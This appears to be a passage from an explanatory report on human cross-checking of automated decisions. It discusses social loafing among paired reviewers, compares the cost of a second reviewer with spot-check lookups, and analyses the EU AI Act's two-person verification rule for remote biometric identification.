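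*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a typical test in which thirty-six people did three tasks from the control room of a chemical plant, either alone or with a partner. One task was to cross-check an automated process that was highly reliable but critical for safety. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews two studies of cross-checking in such a plant, and in both, people checked less when they had a partner. In one of them, two partners together did not check significantly more of the automated decisions than one person did alone. Two aviation studies likewise found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

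A moderate drop in each person's effort can cancel the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer working alone checks 60% of the items. If two reviewers each check 37%, choosing items independently, together they cover 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

These experiments had two people working at the same time, whereas a second reviewer often starts after the first has finished. They also involved automated control systems, not AI-written text. In screening, double reading finds more cancers, so loafing doesn't cancel the whole benefit there. Still, organisations have good reason to record what each person checked and caught. Making one person responsible for each check also makes it harder to assume that someone else has done it.

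### Two ways to spend the same money

To compare a second review with looking statements up, suppose that a reviewer of kind A from the earlier examples has checked 1,000 statements, 100 of them wrong, and passed 832. Of those, 810 are right and 22 are wrong (4 easy errors and 18 hard ones). A second reviewer of kind A could read the 832 statements in 20 hours. Alternatively, someone could look up individual statements in their sources at five minutes each. Assume that a lookup always shows whether a statement is right.

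The second reviewer would flag 5.6 more errors on average, along with 81 sound statements. Settling those 87 flags takes 87 lookups, and the 20 hours of reading would pay for another 240. The fair comparison is therefore between the second reviewer and 327 lookups:

| Use of the same money | Extra errors found |
|---|---|
| Second reviewer of kind A | 5.6 |
| Looking up 327 of the 832 passed statements at random | 8.6 |
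| Looking up 327 of the 400 passed statements that cite a case, if all 18 hard errors are among them | 14.7 |

Random lookups find somewhat more errors than the second reviewer, but only because they are quick. If each took more than about ten minutes, the second reviewer would find more. The larger gain comes from knowing where the first reviewer's blind spot is. If an organisation thought the hard errors were in the case citations when they were in the figures, it could use all 327 lookups without finding any of those errors. It therefore makes sense to measure what the first reviewer misses before paying for a targeted check.

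### The two-person rule in EU law

European law will require redundant review when AI is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Under paragraph 5 of the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, for instance to unlock a phone.

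The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the most serious uses of the technology could therefore be exempt.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rule's start to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

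The word "separately" seems to require two acts of verification, but it does not ensure that the two people's errors are independent. The EU AI Act's *Recital 73*, which explains the purpose of the rule, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that automatic records of the separate verifications could be enough. Neither the rule nor the recital requires that the second person be unaware of the first's decision, or that either person compare the faces before seeing the system's match. Both people could have the same training and look at the same two photographs.

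Two reviewers who worked completely separately would still find the same cases difficult, as Eckhardt and Lee described, because a close resemblance that misleads one person is likely to mislead the other.

The rule can also prevent only one kind of error, the false match. The two people see a case only when the system reports a match, so they can't find a person whom the system failed to recognise. False matches are the right error to target if the aim is to protect people from wrongful identification.

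Organisations could better serve the rule's purpose by having each reviewer pick the best match from several similar faces before seeing the system's choice, and by giving one reviewer other evidence, such as where the person being identified was at the time. Both ideas are inferences from the research on reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with expensive tests of whether oversight works. A log with two names would satisfy a checklist, but to learn whether the second reviewer prevents mistakes, a regulator would need to plant false matches and count how many both reviewers confirm.
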